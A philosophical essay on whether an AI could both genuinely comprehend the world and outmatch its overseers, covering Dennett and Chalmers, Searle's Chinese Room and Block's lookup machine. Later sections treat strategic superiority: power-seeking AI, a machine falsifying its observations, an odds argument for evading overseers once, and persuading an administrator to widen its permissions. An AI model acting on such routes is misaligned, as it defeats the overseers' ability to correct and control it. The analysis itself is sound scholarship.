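# Could an AI both genuinely understand the world and outmatch its overseers?

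## What is being combined, and what "possible" can mean

Philosophers, computer scientists and a few mathematicians have argued for decades about what machines could become. One question is whether a machine could both genuinely understand the world, as a person does, and outmatch the people who supervise it. Some writers treat this as a question about what words mean, and others as a question about the laws of nature, engineering, or what anyone ought to build. Much of the disagreement arises because people use "possible" in these different senses.

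In March 2019, the philosophers of mind Daniel Dennett and David Chalmers debated a closely related question, whether superintelligence (an intellect far beyond the human one) is possible. In the published transcript, Brockman (2019), *Is Superintelligence Impossible?*, neither says it is impossible.

Chalmers based his argument on a loop that the statistician I. J. Good had described long before. If engineers build a program that is as good as they are at designing artificial intelligence (AI), an improved version will be better at it than they are within a year or two. That version can design a program better than itself, because people designed it and it is better at design than people are. Its successor repeats the step, perhaps until there are systems as far beyond humans as humans are beyond mice. The argument requires each step to yield a large enough gain to make the next one possible,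 which Chalmers assumed and did not show. But he claimed only that this outcome is possible, and he added that it would not happen in twenty years or in fifty.

Dennett said he disagreed with almost nothing in this, but he objected to the emphasis. He said a bridge across the Atlantic is possible, but nobody will build one in a thousand years because it would cost too much and be foolish. He put conscious, autonomous AI in the same class. A companion essay, *Will AI Achieve Consciousness?* (Dennett, 2019), gives part of his reasoning. In it, he recalled asking his students for the specifications of a robot that could sign a binding contract on its own account. The difficulty is how to penalize the robot for breaking the contract. Prison would barely inconvenience it, and dismantling it would not kill it if somebody had kept a copy of its software, so it could not make a credible promise.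 Dennett wanted intelligent tools, with people making the decisions and answering for them.

Chalmers called this a beautiful vision but doubted that it was realistic. Navigation software used to only show drivers the route, until Tesla added a button that let the car follow it. He expected systems that advise to become systems that act in finance too, and above all in war, where a system that only advises a soldier will lose to one that fires. When he asked an audience at West Point, the American military academy, whether the army should prevent superintelligence, they told him that an American one would be better than a Chinese one.

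Chalmers had the better of this exchange, because the bridge is a poor comparison in two respects. Each partial step towards an autonomous machine can be sold, whereas half a bridge across the Atlantic is worth nothing. An autonomous machine can also give its builder a lead over rivals, which a bridge does not. If each party gains by going first, the harm to everyone taken together does little to stop a project. Dennett half conceded this, saying that if market pressure really does make autonomous AI inevitable, "we're in for a very bad future indeed".

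Seen from 2026, Chalmers and Dennett both sound far too sure that progress would be slow. Chalmers ruled out general human-level intelligence within twenty years and gave it a "maybe" for the century. His twenty years run to 2039, so events have not refuted him. Dennett's baseline was Watson, the IBM system that had won the television quiz *Jeopardy!*. He called it a fraction of one percent of an intelligent conscious AI, with many person-centuries of work still to do, and later told Tufts Now (2020) that he did not expect conscious AI even within half a century. Watson was the wrong baseline. Chalmers himself remarked that evening that it was a feat of knowledge engineering, and that the exciting work was on systems that learn. Those systems are the ones that have since advanced. Shevlin (2025), in *Behaviourism's Revenge*, described a change within a decade from powerful but narrow tools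 to systems that capture much of the complexity of human behaviour. Dennett also observed, correctly for 2019, that nobody had yet formed the new pattern-finding networks into anything like an agent with goals, but developers now build and sell such agents.

The philosopher Andy Clark thought the debate was limited because the two men had mostly discussed "passive AI minds", which digest large bodies of data and optimise whatever objective they are given. His commentary is excerpted in Bownds (2019), *Is Superintelligence Impossible?* Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who did most to popularise the word "superintelligence", wrote in a piece for Edge that human-level AI might take a couple of decades, many decades or centuries. He added that nobody could know which, and that each possibility deserved a meaningful probability.

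### The two properties

*Competence* means reliably producing the right results in some range of tasks, whatever process produces them. *Comprehension* means grasping what one is dealing with and why. The two usually occur together in people, so it is easy to take one as proof of the other. Dennett spent much of his career arguing against this inference. He used the phrase *competence without comprehension* for skilled performance by something that does not grasp what it is doing.

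Dennett found the idea in both Charles Darwin and Alan Turing, the mathematician who laid the foundations of computing. A critic of Darwin complained in 1868 that on his theory one could make "a perfect and beautiful machine" without knowing how to make it. The critic meant to show that the theory was absurd, but Dennett (2009), in *Darwin's "strange inversion of reasoning"*, took the complaint as an accurate summary, since natural selection produces well-designed animals without understanding anything. Turing's version concerned arithmetic. As the philosopher Alva Noë put it in NHPR's *Is The Concern Artificial Intelligence — Or Autonomy?*, a mechanical device with no insight can compute anything that is precise enough to be computed.

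Rats learn in a single trial to avoid a smell they have met together with illness, which psychologists call the Garcia effect. The rat relies only on the smell, so an experimenter can easily trick it, even though its behavior looks like insight. In *Comment to Clatterbuck*, Dennett (2018) wrote that the rat has "a cheap substitute for a more comprehending model". He also held that comprehension, where it exists at all, is partial and variable, in humans too. Philosophers disagree about what comprehension is. Some identify it with an ability to do and explain the right things in varied circumstances, some with an internal model of the subject matter, and some with meaning that belongs to the thinker itself and does not depend on how others interpret its words.

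Comprehension is also different from consciousness, the having of experiences, which took up much of the Brooklyn evening. Dennett linked the two closely. He said human consciousness is distinctive because people can examine their own inner states, then examine that examination, and so on indefinitely. A reader who thinks a machine could understand chemistry and feel nothing will want to keep comprehension and consciousness separate.

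The other property, *strategic superiority*, is a relation between an AI system and its *overseers*, the people and institutions that supervise it and can correct or stop it. A system has strategic superiority if it reliably gets its way where its interests conflict with theirs, because it plans, predicts and persuades better than they do.

Superintelligence is a stronger notion than strategic superiority in one way and a weaker one in another. Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, defined it as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains" in nearly every area, and he counted social skill, wisdom and creativity in science among those areas. His later, better-known definition is an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. Both definitions are stronger in that they require breadth, whereas a system could outmanoeuvre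 its overseers and still be bad at poetry. The 1998 definition is weaker in that it compares the system only with individual brains. Bostrom noted that companies and the scientific community can do things no individual can, but he did not count them as superintelligences because they are not intellects and perform badly in many fields. An AI system's overseers are usually organisations like these, with many people, records and locked doors, so a system that outperformed each member individually would not necessarily outmatch the organisation. Bostrom also left open whether a superintelligence would be conscious. Proving that superintelligence is possible would therefore not prove that comprehension and strategic superiority can go together.

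Since the two properties are distinct, there are four cases.

| Comprehension | Strategic superiority over overseers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | A thermostat, which keeps a room at 20 degrees and which anyone can reset |
| Yes | No | A junior employee, who understands the work and whose manager can overrule or dismiss her |
| No | Yes, within the game | A chess engine against its operator |
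| Yes | Yes | The disputed case |

The chess engine beats its operator every time on the board, where their aims conflict, but it has no power off the board, and the operator can close the laptop. The example therefore shows that superiority without comprehension is possible in one narrow contest. It doesn't settle whether this could hold in the open world, where the contest would include control of the machine itself. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist, asked Dennett a related question in Brooklyn. Couldn't programs with goals in the real world be as competent as one likes, as the program AlphaGo is at Go, and still not be conscious? Dennett agreed that very intelligent systems need not be conscious in any interesting way.

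The entries under "comprehension" are also oversimplified. If Dennett is right that understanding comes in degrees, a system may fall somewhere between the chess engine and the disputed case, and people who agree about everything it does can still disagree about which row it belongs in.

### Four senses of "possible"

A thing is *conceptually coherent* if its description does not contradict itself, as the description of a square circle does. It is *physically possible* if it is coherent and breaks no theorem of mathematics or law of nature. A perpetual motion machine is conceivable but not physically possible. A thing is *feasible* if people could achieve it with means and effort actually available to them. It may be all of these and still not be *worth doing*. Dennett said that the Atlantic bridge would cost too much, which concerns feasibility, and that it would be foolish, which concerns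 worth, but he did not separate the two. The distinction hardly matters for a bridge, but it matters for AI because somebody may carry out a project that is feasible but unwise.

Dennett's own argument for conscious AI starts from the claim that "we're robots made of robots made of robots." On his view, a person consists of cells, and cells consist of molecular machinery, with no secret ingredient. If that is right, then because people are conscious and understand things, some arrangements of mindless parts do too. Comprehension in a physical mechanism is therefore coherent and breaks no law of nature. Dennett's next step, that one could in principle make such a creature out of other materials, goes beyond the example, because every instance so far consists of living cells.

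Feasibility remains an open question. Dennett made this point himself the same evening, noting that the brain has some 86 billion neurons, that the surrounding glial cells may do part of the thinking, and that science may have "a laughably impoverished view" of how it all works. Strategic superiority also remains open, because the existence of people proves only that something can understand as well as people do, not that anything could understand that well and also outmatch them.

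Arguments for impossibility can overreach in the same way, usually by inferring a limit on all machines from a limit on the machines of the day. In 1887 the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce claimed that "every reasoning machine" lacks originality and initiative, a remark that *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?* quotes with approval. Peirce's evidence came from mechanical devices, which could not show that the claim holds for every machine, even if it does.

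Even enthusiasts misjudge which limits will last. In his 1998 paper, Bostrom wrote that backpropagation, the standard method for training neural networks, works for up to a few thousand artificial neurons but "doesn't scale well", and that silicon technology as it then stood would reach its physical limit in about 2007. Developers now use backpropagation to train networks with many billions of adjustable connections, on silicon chips. Bostrom took both limits as reasons to look for other learning rules and other ways of making chips, not as permanent barriers to AI. The same paper also mentions the Bekenstein bound, which caps the information that a given volume can hold with a given amount of energy. This limit applies to any machine, whoever builds it and whatever it is made of. An argument that no machine could ever combine comprehension with strategic superiority needs a premise as general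 as that, and a list of current systems' mistakes, however long, is not such a premise. Dennett distinguished current limits from permanent ones when he wrote in 2019 that AI systems "do not (yet)" have goals or strategies of their own.

### Four answers

Some say the idea of a machine that both genuinely understands the world and outmatches its overseers is incoherent. John Searle made this objection to the first part, arguing that running a computer program can never by itself amount to understanding. Dennett called Searle's argument a defective thought experiment. Steven Pinker has raised similar doubts about the second part, the notion of an all-round superior intelligence.

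Others find the idea coherent but hold that it is *physically impossible*, in a broad sense that includes mathematical impossibility. Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith give the fullest recent version of this view, arguing that no mathematical model can capture what a mind does.

A third group thinks such a machine is *possible but unbuilt*. Bostrom (2014), in *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen*, considered human-level machine intelligence very likely if science and technology continue to advance, and superintelligence likely to follow shortly after. Chalmers and Dennett also belong here, though Dennett hoped no one would build one.

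And some think the combination is *partly here*. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, maintains that today's chatbots already understand what people say to them, and he expects later machines to outwit people.

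## Genuine comprehension and the argument that no program can have it

Hinton and Searle contradict each other only if they mean the same thing by "understand", which is doubtful. The three accounts of comprehension differ over what someone would have to learn about a machine to know whether it comprehends anything.

### Three accounts of comprehension

On the *ability account*, comprehending something means being able to explain it, apply it, extend it to unfamiliar cases, and say what would happen if some detail changed. Dennett held a view of this kind, which fits his claim that comprehension comes in degrees. A pupil who can recite the rule for adding fractions comprehends a little, and one who can explain why the rule works comprehends more. The evidence comes from tests, and the useful tests are those for which nobody could have prepared the answers. For example, an experimenter who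 fools a rat with a harmless smell has found a limit to the rat's understanding of poison.

On the *internal-model account*, a system comprehends a subject if it contains an accurate model of that subject and draws its answers from the model. Suppose two people give equally good directions on the London Underground, one from a memorised list of journeys and the other from a map in her head. Only the second comprehends the network and can work out a new route when a station closes. To test whether a system uses such a model, a researcher has to look inside the system for a structure that corresponds to the subject, alter it, and see whether the answers change accordingly.

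It is hard to say what makes an internal state a model of one thing and not another. Campero, Shiller and colleagues (2025), in *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?*, describe a circuit with two inputs that outputs five volts only when both inputs are at five volts. An engineer who reads five volts as 1 and zero volts as 0 will call it an AND gate, because it outputs 1 only when both inputs are 1. An engineer who reads the voltages the other way round will call it an OR gate, and nothing in the circuit makes either of them wrong. The philosopher Rosa Cao, whose work they cite, argues that a representation depends on something downstream that uses it for a purpose. If she is right, a researcher who finds a map-like pattern inside a machine still has to show that the machine uses it.

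Searle's *intrinsic account* of comprehension rests on *intentionality*, which *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (Searle, 1980) defines as the feature of certain mental states by which they are directed at, or about, things in the world. The printed word "hamburger" is about hamburgers only because readers take it that way, whereas a person's thought about a hamburger needs no reader to give it meaning. On this account, to comprehend is to have states that, like the thought, have their own meaning. Searle later tied such states closely to consciousness.

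On the intrinsic account, behaviour is only provisional evidence of understanding. Searle granted that if a robot behaved just like a person, people who knew nothing more about it would find it "irresistible" to attribute a mind to it, but he thought they would stop once they learned it was running a program. People attribute minds to dogs and monkeys because the animals' behaviour makes no sense otherwise and because they are visibly made of similar stuff to humans. Decisive evidence would have to concern the causes at work inside a system. Nobody yet knows enough about how brains produce intentionality to check for the same causes in anything else, so for now the account has no usable test.

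### The Chinese Room

Searle's original target was a program that Roger Schank and his colleagues had written at Yale to answer questions about stories. In one example, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burned to a crisp, and he storms out without paying. Asked whether he ate the hamburger, people answer no, although the story never says so. Schank's program could do the same because it stored information about what usually happens in restaurants. Searle was attacking "strong AI", the view that a computer with the right program literally understands. He did not object to "weak AI", the view that such programs are useful tools for studying the mind.

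Searle, who knew no Chinese, imagined himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing and a set of rules in English. He uses the rules to choose which symbols to hand out in response to others, identifying every symbol by its shape alone. The people outside call one batch a story, another batch questions, and the symbols he hands back answers, but he knows none of this. In time his answers become indistinguishable from a native speaker's. He also answers questions about stories in English, and to the people outside, his answers in both languages look equally good. Yet he understands the English and not a word of the Chinese. Searle argued that a computer running the Chinese program has nothing that he lacks, so it does not understand Chinese either.

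Ten years later Searle (1990), in *Is the Brain's Mind a Computer Program?*, set the argument out as axioms and conclusions. In outline it runs:

1. Programs are formal. They consist of rules for manipulating symbols, whatever the symbols stand for.
2. Minds have contents. A thought about an election is about the election.
3. Manipulating symbols does not by itself amount to meaning, and does not guarantee it.
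4. So running a program does not by itself amount to having a mind, and does not guarantee one.
5. Brains cause minds.
6. So anything else that caused a mind would need causal powers at least equal to those of brains, and it could not get them just by running a program.

The argument depends almost entirely on step 3, which the story of the room is meant to support. Searle regarded this step as a logical truth and gave a further argument for it. Suppose he gets bored in the room and starts reading the symbols as moves in a chess game, while somebody at the window reads them as stock-market predictions. Nothing about how he shuffles the symbols favours one reading over another, so the symbols have no meaning of their own.

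This argument is too hasty, because a reading that fits one exchange will not usually fit every exchange the room could have produced. Campero and colleagues report the standard reply to such puzzles: a device counts as multiplying only if it would give the right product for every pair of numbers, so turning three and three into nine once is not enough. Similarly, the man who reads a Chinese conversation as chess will soon reach an illegal move. This requirement rules out many readings, but it does not always leave only one. The gate that can be read as either AND or OR is an example, so Searle is still partly right.

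The conclusion is also much narrower than its reputation suggests. Searle thought that machines can obviously think, since brains are machines. He called it "up for grabs" whether people could make thinking systems out of other materials. He thought it scientifically out of the question that a computer might give off consciousness as his own computers gave off heat and a humming noise, but he said the Chinese Room was not supposed to refute that idea. The argument therefore shows, at most, that a program is not enough for understanding. A computer running a program is also a physical object, and whether that object understands anything is a further question. Yet in 1980 Searle had already declared that the computer's understanding was "zero", not partial like his understanding of German. That claim needs a premise about what electronic hardware cannot do, and the Chinese Room doesn't supply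 one.

### The replies

The most popular objection, the *systems reply*, holds that the man is only one part of a larger system, as a neuron is one part of a brain, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rules and the symbols, leave the room and do all the work in his head. Everything in the system would then be in him, and Searle argued that since he still wouldn't understand Chinese, neither would the system.

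Ordinary computing offers a counterexample to the principle behind this answer. Computers often run one program that carries out the instructions of another, and the second can play chess even if the first can't. In the same way, the man might carry out a process that understands Chinese without understanding it himself, even if it all happens in his head. Searle replied to a version of this argument that the English-speaking part of the man knows that "hamburger" refers to hamburgers, whereas the Chinese part knows only that one squiggle follows another. But this describes what the man knows about the symbols, which nobody disputes, rather than whether the process understands them.

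Searle's better complaint was that if an input, an output and a program in between were enough for understanding, then stomachs would understand, since one can describe digestion as information processing. The computer scientist John McCarthy had written that machines as simple as thermostats can be said to have beliefs. Searle's objection works against anyone who counts all processing as understanding. It does not work against the ability account, because a stomach cannot answer questions about hamburgers. Searle also rightly accused defenders of the systems reply of insisting, without argument, that the system must understand, but he gave no more argument for his own claim that it could not.

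The *robot reply* proposes putting the computer in a robot with a camera, arms and legs, so that its symbols have real connections with the things they stand for. Searle first noted that this gives up strong AI, because it concedes that thinking is more than manipulating symbols. He then imagined himself inside the robot. The camera's signals reach him as more Chinese symbols and the symbols he hands out move the legs, but he knows nothing about either, so he concluded that adding a body changes nothing. But the proposal was that the robot understands, not the man inside it, so Searle's answer is only as good as his answer to the systems reply.

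The *brain-simulator reply* is harder to dismiss. It imagines a program that reproduces, synapse by synapse, the firing of neurons in the brain of a native Chinese speaker who is reading the story. According to the reply, if we deny that this machine understands the story, we have no grounds for saying that the speaker does. Searle responded by replacing the computer with a set of water pipes, in which every connection corresponds to a synapse, and having the man in the room open and close the valves according to the rules. The pipes produce answers in Chinese, but Searle argued that neither the man nor the pipes understand them. He compared the simulated brain to a simulated rainstorm, which doesn't make anyone wet. He concluded that the simulation copies the pattern of the firings but leaves out what matters, which is the power of real neurons to produce mental states.

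A simulated storm is not a storm, but a simulated calculation does give the sum, so the comparison with rain works only if understanding is more like a storm than a calculation. Searle contrasted an artificial heart, which pumps blood, with a computer model of a heart, which does not. Ned O'Gorman, writing in The Hedgehog Review (2014), asked whether the artificial heart can skip a beat in terror or grow stronger with exercise. It duplicates one thing that hearts do and leaves out the rest. To apply the example to minds, one would first have to know which of the brain's many activities corresponds to pumping, and the two sides disagree about that.

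Searle argued in 1990 that his argument also applies to neural networks, which modern AI systems use instead of books of rules. He replaced the room with a gym full of people who speak only English, each doing the job of one node in a network. Nobody in the gym understands Chinese. He also held that the argument applies to both parallel networks and ordinary step-by-step computers or to neither, because an ordinary computer can carry out any computation that a parallel network can.

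The philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland replied that somebody who doubts that light is electromagnetic might likewise shake a magnet in a dark room, see no glow, and think the theory refuted. Searle answered that electromagnetism has physical effects, while symbols as such have none except to cause the program's next step. He added that if the Churchlands meant the physical effects of the hardware, they had abandoned strong AI, which says that the hardware is irrelevant. That is a good answer to strong AI as he defined it. A critic can accept it and still hold that the pattern of causes and effects inside a running machine is what matters. Such a pattern is physical, and neurons, silicon and even water pipes might share it.

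### A machine that looks everything up

Searle never said what was in the rule book. It might describe a simulated brain or list what to say in every situation. Ned Block argued in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) that the difference matters. He defended *psychologism*, the doctrine that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the kind of information processing that produces it. He held that two systems could behave alike in every actual and possible situation and still differ in intelligence.

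His example was a machine that works entirely by looking things up. Programmers write out in advance every sensible conversation up to a certain length. When somebody types a remark, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins the same way and prints the next line. It converses as well as a thoughtful person until the stored conversations run out.

The size of the list is easy to estimate. Take an alphabet of 30 symbols (the letters, a space and a few punctuation marks) and conversations of 1,000 characters, which is less than a page of print. Each of the 1,000 positions can hold any of the 30 symbols, so the number of possible strings is

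30^1000 = 10^(1000 × log₁₀ 30) ≈ 10^1477.

The observable universe contains roughly 10^80 atoms. With one atom for each entry, the table would need the atoms of about 10^1397 such universes. Most of these strings are gibberish, and the programmers could leave them out. But even if only two symbols could sensibly come next at any point, 2^1000 strings, or about 10^301, would remain. That is still far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, so nobody could ever build the machine, although it is conceivable.

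Block's machine, as a conceivable case, is a problem for the ability account. Within its 1,000-character limit, it explains, applies and answers what-if questions as well as anyone, yet hardly anyone wants to say that it comprehends. A defender can reply that the comprehension belongs to the programmers, who had to work out all the answers, and that the machine could produce nothing beyond the limit. Both points are true, but they amount to admitting that it matters where the answers come from, which is most of what Block wanted. The internal-model account avoids this problem because it denies comprehension to a machine that has only a list of answers and no model.

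A real machine that converses well on subjects nobody prepared can't be looking up its answers in a list, because the list would be too large to build. It must generate them from something vastly more compact, which it can do only by exploiting regularities in language and in what people talk about. This gives some reason to expect a model inside a machine that performs well over a wide range, and theorems about goal-directed agents give more. It doesn't prove comprehension, since the rat's rule about smells is compact too. The serious doubt about a machine that handles an enormous variety of new questions is whether its compact method captures the subject or a simpler substitute for it.

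### The case from biology

Searle's own positive view is called *biological naturalism*. On this view, mental states are biological phenomena, like digestion and photosynthesis, and specific processes in the brain cause them. Searle gave the example of thirst, some kinds of which come from neurons in the hypothalamus that fire because of the molecule angiotensin II. This is evidence about how brains produce thirst, but it doesn't show that nothing else could produce it, and Searle did not claim that it did.

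The neuroscientist Anil Seth is probably the best-known defender of a biological view today. As Campero and colleagues summarise him, consciousness may be restricted to living systems because it is grounded in the body's need to regulate itself. That need runs through every level of an organism, down to its cells, so mind and material can't be separated as cleanly as software and hardware. This gives the biological view a reason why the material should matter, which Searle's version mostly lacked.

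Cao's more detailed argument responds to Chalmers, who defends the opposite view by imagining that surgeons replace a brain's neurons one at a time with silicon parts that do the same job. Cao objects that a neuron's job includes constantly changing its own connections and responding to many chemicals in ways that vary with place and history. A part that did all this might have to be so much like a neuron that the surgeons could not make the swap Chalmers describes. Her objection is strong only if minds depend on all that detail rather than on some coarser pattern, and nobody has settled whether they do.

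Not all such views claim that conscious machines are impossible, though people often quote them as if they did. In November 2025, Campero and colleagues published a scheme that sorts fourteen objections to consciousness in digital machines by how much they claim and by whether they concern what the system does, the method it uses, or the physical material that carries out the method.

| Degree of force | What the objection claims | Example |
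|---|---|---|
| 1 | Consciousness depends on something besides computation, which a digital machine might still have | Evan Thompson's view that it comes from the way living things produce and maintain themselves |
| 2 | A digital machine could have the right structure only with great difficulty | Seth's biological view |
| 3 | No digital machine could have the right structure | Integrated information theory |

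Seth's position is therefore degree 2, because he considers consciousness in digital machines improbable but has not shown it to be impossible. The four authors disagree with one another about how good the objections are. They leave the Chinese Room unclassified because they find it unclear whether Searle was attacking only old-fashioned rule-following programs or every kind of computation. Searle's gym example shows that he meant every kind. His disclaimers put the argument at degree 1, because he denied that computation is enough but left open what hardware might add.

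Integrated information theory is a much-debated attempt to measure consciousness by how tightly the parts of a system act on one another. Campero and colleagues reproduce an example with three small circuits that each count eight pulses and then signal. The circuits pass through matching sequences of states and differ only in their wiring. By the theory's measure, one is a richly integrated whole, another has a poorer structure, and the third splits into separate parts. The theory also gives a score of zero to any network in which signals travel only forwards, and such networks can reproduce any input-output behaviour. So, on this theory, for any conscious system there could be an unconscious one that acts identically.

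Unlike Block's table, this double need not be absurdly large. For a task of fixed length, an engineer could copy a looping network once for each step and chain the copies together, so its size would grow only in proportion to the number of steps. If the theory is true, an observer can learn very little about consciousness from behaviour, even among machines people could build.

Some researchers hold the contrary view. In *Testing the Machine Consciousness Hypothesis*, Fitz (2025) assumes that consciousness is a functional property that does not depend on what a system is made of, and that systems able to perceive their own perceiving can have it. The paper proposes a research programme and does not report evidence that the hypothesis is true. Neither side yet has an experiment that would settle the matter.

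This bears on comprehension only if comprehension requires consciousness, as Searle came to think. Under the ability and internal-model accounts, machines could comprehend even if Seth is right.

### Searle's review of Bostrom

Searle reviewed Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* in *What Your Computer Can't Know*, published in The New York Review of Books in October 2014. He concluded from his philosophy that superintelligent computers rising up to kill people "is not a real danger". He distinguished features of the world that exist whatever anyone thinks, such as mountains, from features that exist only because people treat things a certain way, such as money. He argued that computation in a machine is like money, since it takes conscious people to interpret what the circuits do as computing. He concluded that a computer has no beliefs, desires or motives of its own, and so cannot be malicious.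 He also argued that Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov, did not literally play chess, because it was not conscious of playing.

The computer scientist Bill Hibbard (2014) replied within weeks in *Comment on John Searle's "What Your Computer Can't Know"*, arguing that Searle had things backwards because the danger of AI lies in its behaviour. He gave examples that involve no ill will. A machine might tamper with its own observations so that they falsely indicate all is well. If its goal is human approval, it might alter the humans who give it. And people competing with one another might use powerful machines carelessly.

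Searle's own text supports this objection. In a passage that Hibbard quotes, Searle allowed that it doesn't matter whether a computer is conscious when it flies aircraft or drives cars. He also found it easy to imagine robots that somebody had programmed to kill every human in sight. If an unconscious machine can kill because a person told it to, it can also kill without any motive because a person gave it badly chosen instructions.

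The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of advanced AI, answered at greater length in 2015 in *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines*. Its main complaint was that Searle had refuted a position Bostrom did not hold. Bostrom left open in his book whether a superintelligence would be conscious, and he wrote in a footnote that he made no assumption about whether it could have "true intentionality". Unlike Searle, he believed that it could, but he thought the question irrelevant to the book's concerns. Searle mentions neither passage in his review.

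Bostrom worried about a machine that becomes very good at predicting the results of its actions and at choosing the actions that best serve whatever goal it has. MIRI quotes Stuart Russell on how this could cause harm. If a machine optimises a quantity that depends on only some of the variables it can affect, it will often push the others to extreme values, and one of those may be something people care about. MIRI gave a small-scale example from the trading firm Knight Capital, which lost 440 million dollars in forty-five minutes in 2012 because code that was faulty, but not malicious, made millions of unintended trades.

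Searle is right that if malice means a conscious wish to do harm, a machine without consciousness cannot be malicious, and people who describe AI risk as a matter of evil robots are confused. But his reassurance also depends on the premise that only a machine with real motives could reliably bring about outcomes its overseers don't want, and he gave no argument for it. MIRI asked readers to imagine standing on a giant chessboard where Deep Blue directs a robotic knight that can crush them. They would care how well Deep Blue selects moves, not whether it meets a philosopher's definition of a chess player.

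If Searle is right about what comprehension is, and computer hardware adds nothing to the program, then no digital computer could combine comprehension with strategic superiority, because none could comprehend. But a computer without comprehension could still do everything that one with it would do, including making the same plans, sending the same messages and finding the same gaps in its overseers' defences. The overseers could not tell from its conduct that it understood nothing, and would have no reason to treat it differently if they could.

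This would change if some part of planning, or of modelling other minds, turned out to require consciousness. MIRI granted that nobody understands consciousness well enough to rule this out. Searle's work offers little support for the possibility. He wrote in 1980 that a system could, in fact as well as in principle, have human capacities in some field "without having any intentionality at all", and the Chinese Room depends on imagining such a system.

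## Strategic superiority over overseers and whether the idea is coherent

Even if a machine could produce the same plans and messages as a person without understanding them, its overseers would still want to know how good they were. Some sceptics question the idea of superior skill too, because they doubt that "smarter than us" means anything definite enough to be possible or impossible.

### What outmatching someone involves

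Strategic superiority is relative to particular overseers, a particular kind of contest, and the resources each side has, so a change in any of these can change whether a system has it. For example, a chatbot that could persuade one tired employee to approve a payment might fail against a bank that requires two signatures.

The reason for winning also matters. A burglar who finds the door unlocked gets in without outwitting anyone, so he hasn't shown strategic superiority.

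Strategic superiority draws on several skills, and a system can have some without the others. Forecasting is estimating what will happen. Modelling other minds is working out what a particular person believes, wants and will do next. A good poker player can do this without knowing anything about elections. Persuasion is changing what that person does. Carrying out a long plan means keeping it going for weeks and repairing it when a step fails. A system might devise a good plan for getting its overseers to relax a rule, but fail to carry it out because it loses track of what it has told each of them.

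The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, described the kind of system he thought worth worrying about. It outperforms the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as hacking, political strategy or persuasion. It makes and carries out plans based on a model of the world. It also has what he calls *strategic awareness*, meaning its model is good enough to represent the effects of gaining or keeping power over people. Such a system could predict about as well as a human what would happen if it had more computing power or tried to stop people from turning it off.

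The Go program AlphaGo fails this last condition because its model of the world covers only the board. A language model that understood its overseers very well would also fail it, unless it used that understanding to make plans. Carlsmith deliberately set a standard lower than superintelligence.

Strategic awareness concerns what a system knows and uses, so it doesn't imply power. A prisoner may understand what he could do with the keys without having them. At the other extreme, Bostrom's term *decisive strategic advantage* means a lead in technology and other resources large enough for complete world domination. A system could outmatch the dozen people who supervise it with far less than that.

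### Skill and position

Chess players have a precise way of describing how far one player outmatches another. The Elo system gives each player a rating based on past results. If *d* is a player's rating minus the opponent's, the player's expected score per game, counting a win as 1 and a draw as ½, is

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)).

| Rating gap | Expected score of the stronger player | Ratio of the two players' scores |
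|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 1 to 1 |
| 200 | 0.76 | about 3 to 1 |
| 400 | 0.91 | 10 to 1 |
| 800 | 0.99 | 100 to 1 |

The Elo formula uses only the difference between two players' ratings, so a rating of 2,000 can't predict a result without the opponent's rating. Superiority also comes in degrees. A player rated 200 points higher is clearly better but will still lose, on average, about a quarter of the game points.

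The value of a strategic lead depends on how often the parties compete and which of them can survive a loss. If the weaker side wins one game in a hundred and there are no draws, its chance of winning at least one of a hundred independent games is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63 percent. An AI system that needs to evade its overseers only once could therefore be much weaker than they are and still succeed eventually. The same reasoning favours the overseers if they need to catch the system only once because they would then shut it down for good. Real attempts are not independent, since people learn from near misses and an unfixed flaw can be exploited every time.

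The formula also assumes that both players start with the same pieces. If one player has a king and a queen and the other has only a king, the side with the queen can force checkmate within ten moves. A child who has learned the technique will beat the best chess engine from this position, and no improvement to the engine would help. But a player who starts only a knight down against a much weaker opponent may well win, because the opponent will probably blunder the knight back. So skill can make up for some disadvantages of position, but some positions are lost however skilled the player is.

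Overseers start in a stronger position than the AI system, where position means such things as which accounts the system can use, how much money and computing power it controls, who has legal authority over it and who can switch it off. People who warn about superintelligence often point out that chimpanzees' fate is in human hands because humans are cleverer. Carlsmith calls the argument suggestive but "far from airtight". He notes that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice, yet the fate of mice was never in chimpanzees' hands. He adds that chimpanzees had no say in how humans came about, whereas people control much of the process of building AI systems and giving them power.

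In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that people should ask about power, the ability to modify one's environment, instead of intelligence. They accept that AI capabilities will probably increase indefinitely, but believe people can prevent capability from turning into power. They recommend ordinary engineering precautions, such as giving each system access only to what its task requires and making its actions reversible.

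This is sensible as far as it goes, but skill and position are harder to separate in AI oversight than in chess. An overseer's position depends largely on people who follow procedures, and people, unlike chess pieces, can be persuaded. A system that persuades an administrator to widen its permissions has used its skill to improve its position. Precautions are therefore most secure when they don't depend on one person's judgement during a conversation with the system. The security of other precautions depends on how persuasive the system is.

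### Pinker and Aaronson on superintelligence

All this assumes that it makes sense to call a machine a better strategist than people. The best-known recent argument about whether it does is in the blog post *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!*, where the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2022) published an essay by the psychologist Steven Pinker, along with his own response and Pinker's reply.

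Pinker called the concept of general intelligence "meaningless" and proposed to define intelligence as "the ability to use information to attain a goal in an environment". On this definition, whether something is intelligent depends on the goal and the environment. The same basketball play can be smart or stupid depending on whether the team wants to win or lose, and on whether it is playing under professional or college rules. Pinker added that goals do not come with intelligence, so somebody has to build them in, and that no physical system can know every law and fact of its world. He concluded that there are as many intelligences as there are goals and environments, and that the future holds "just better and better gadgets" rather than superintelligence.

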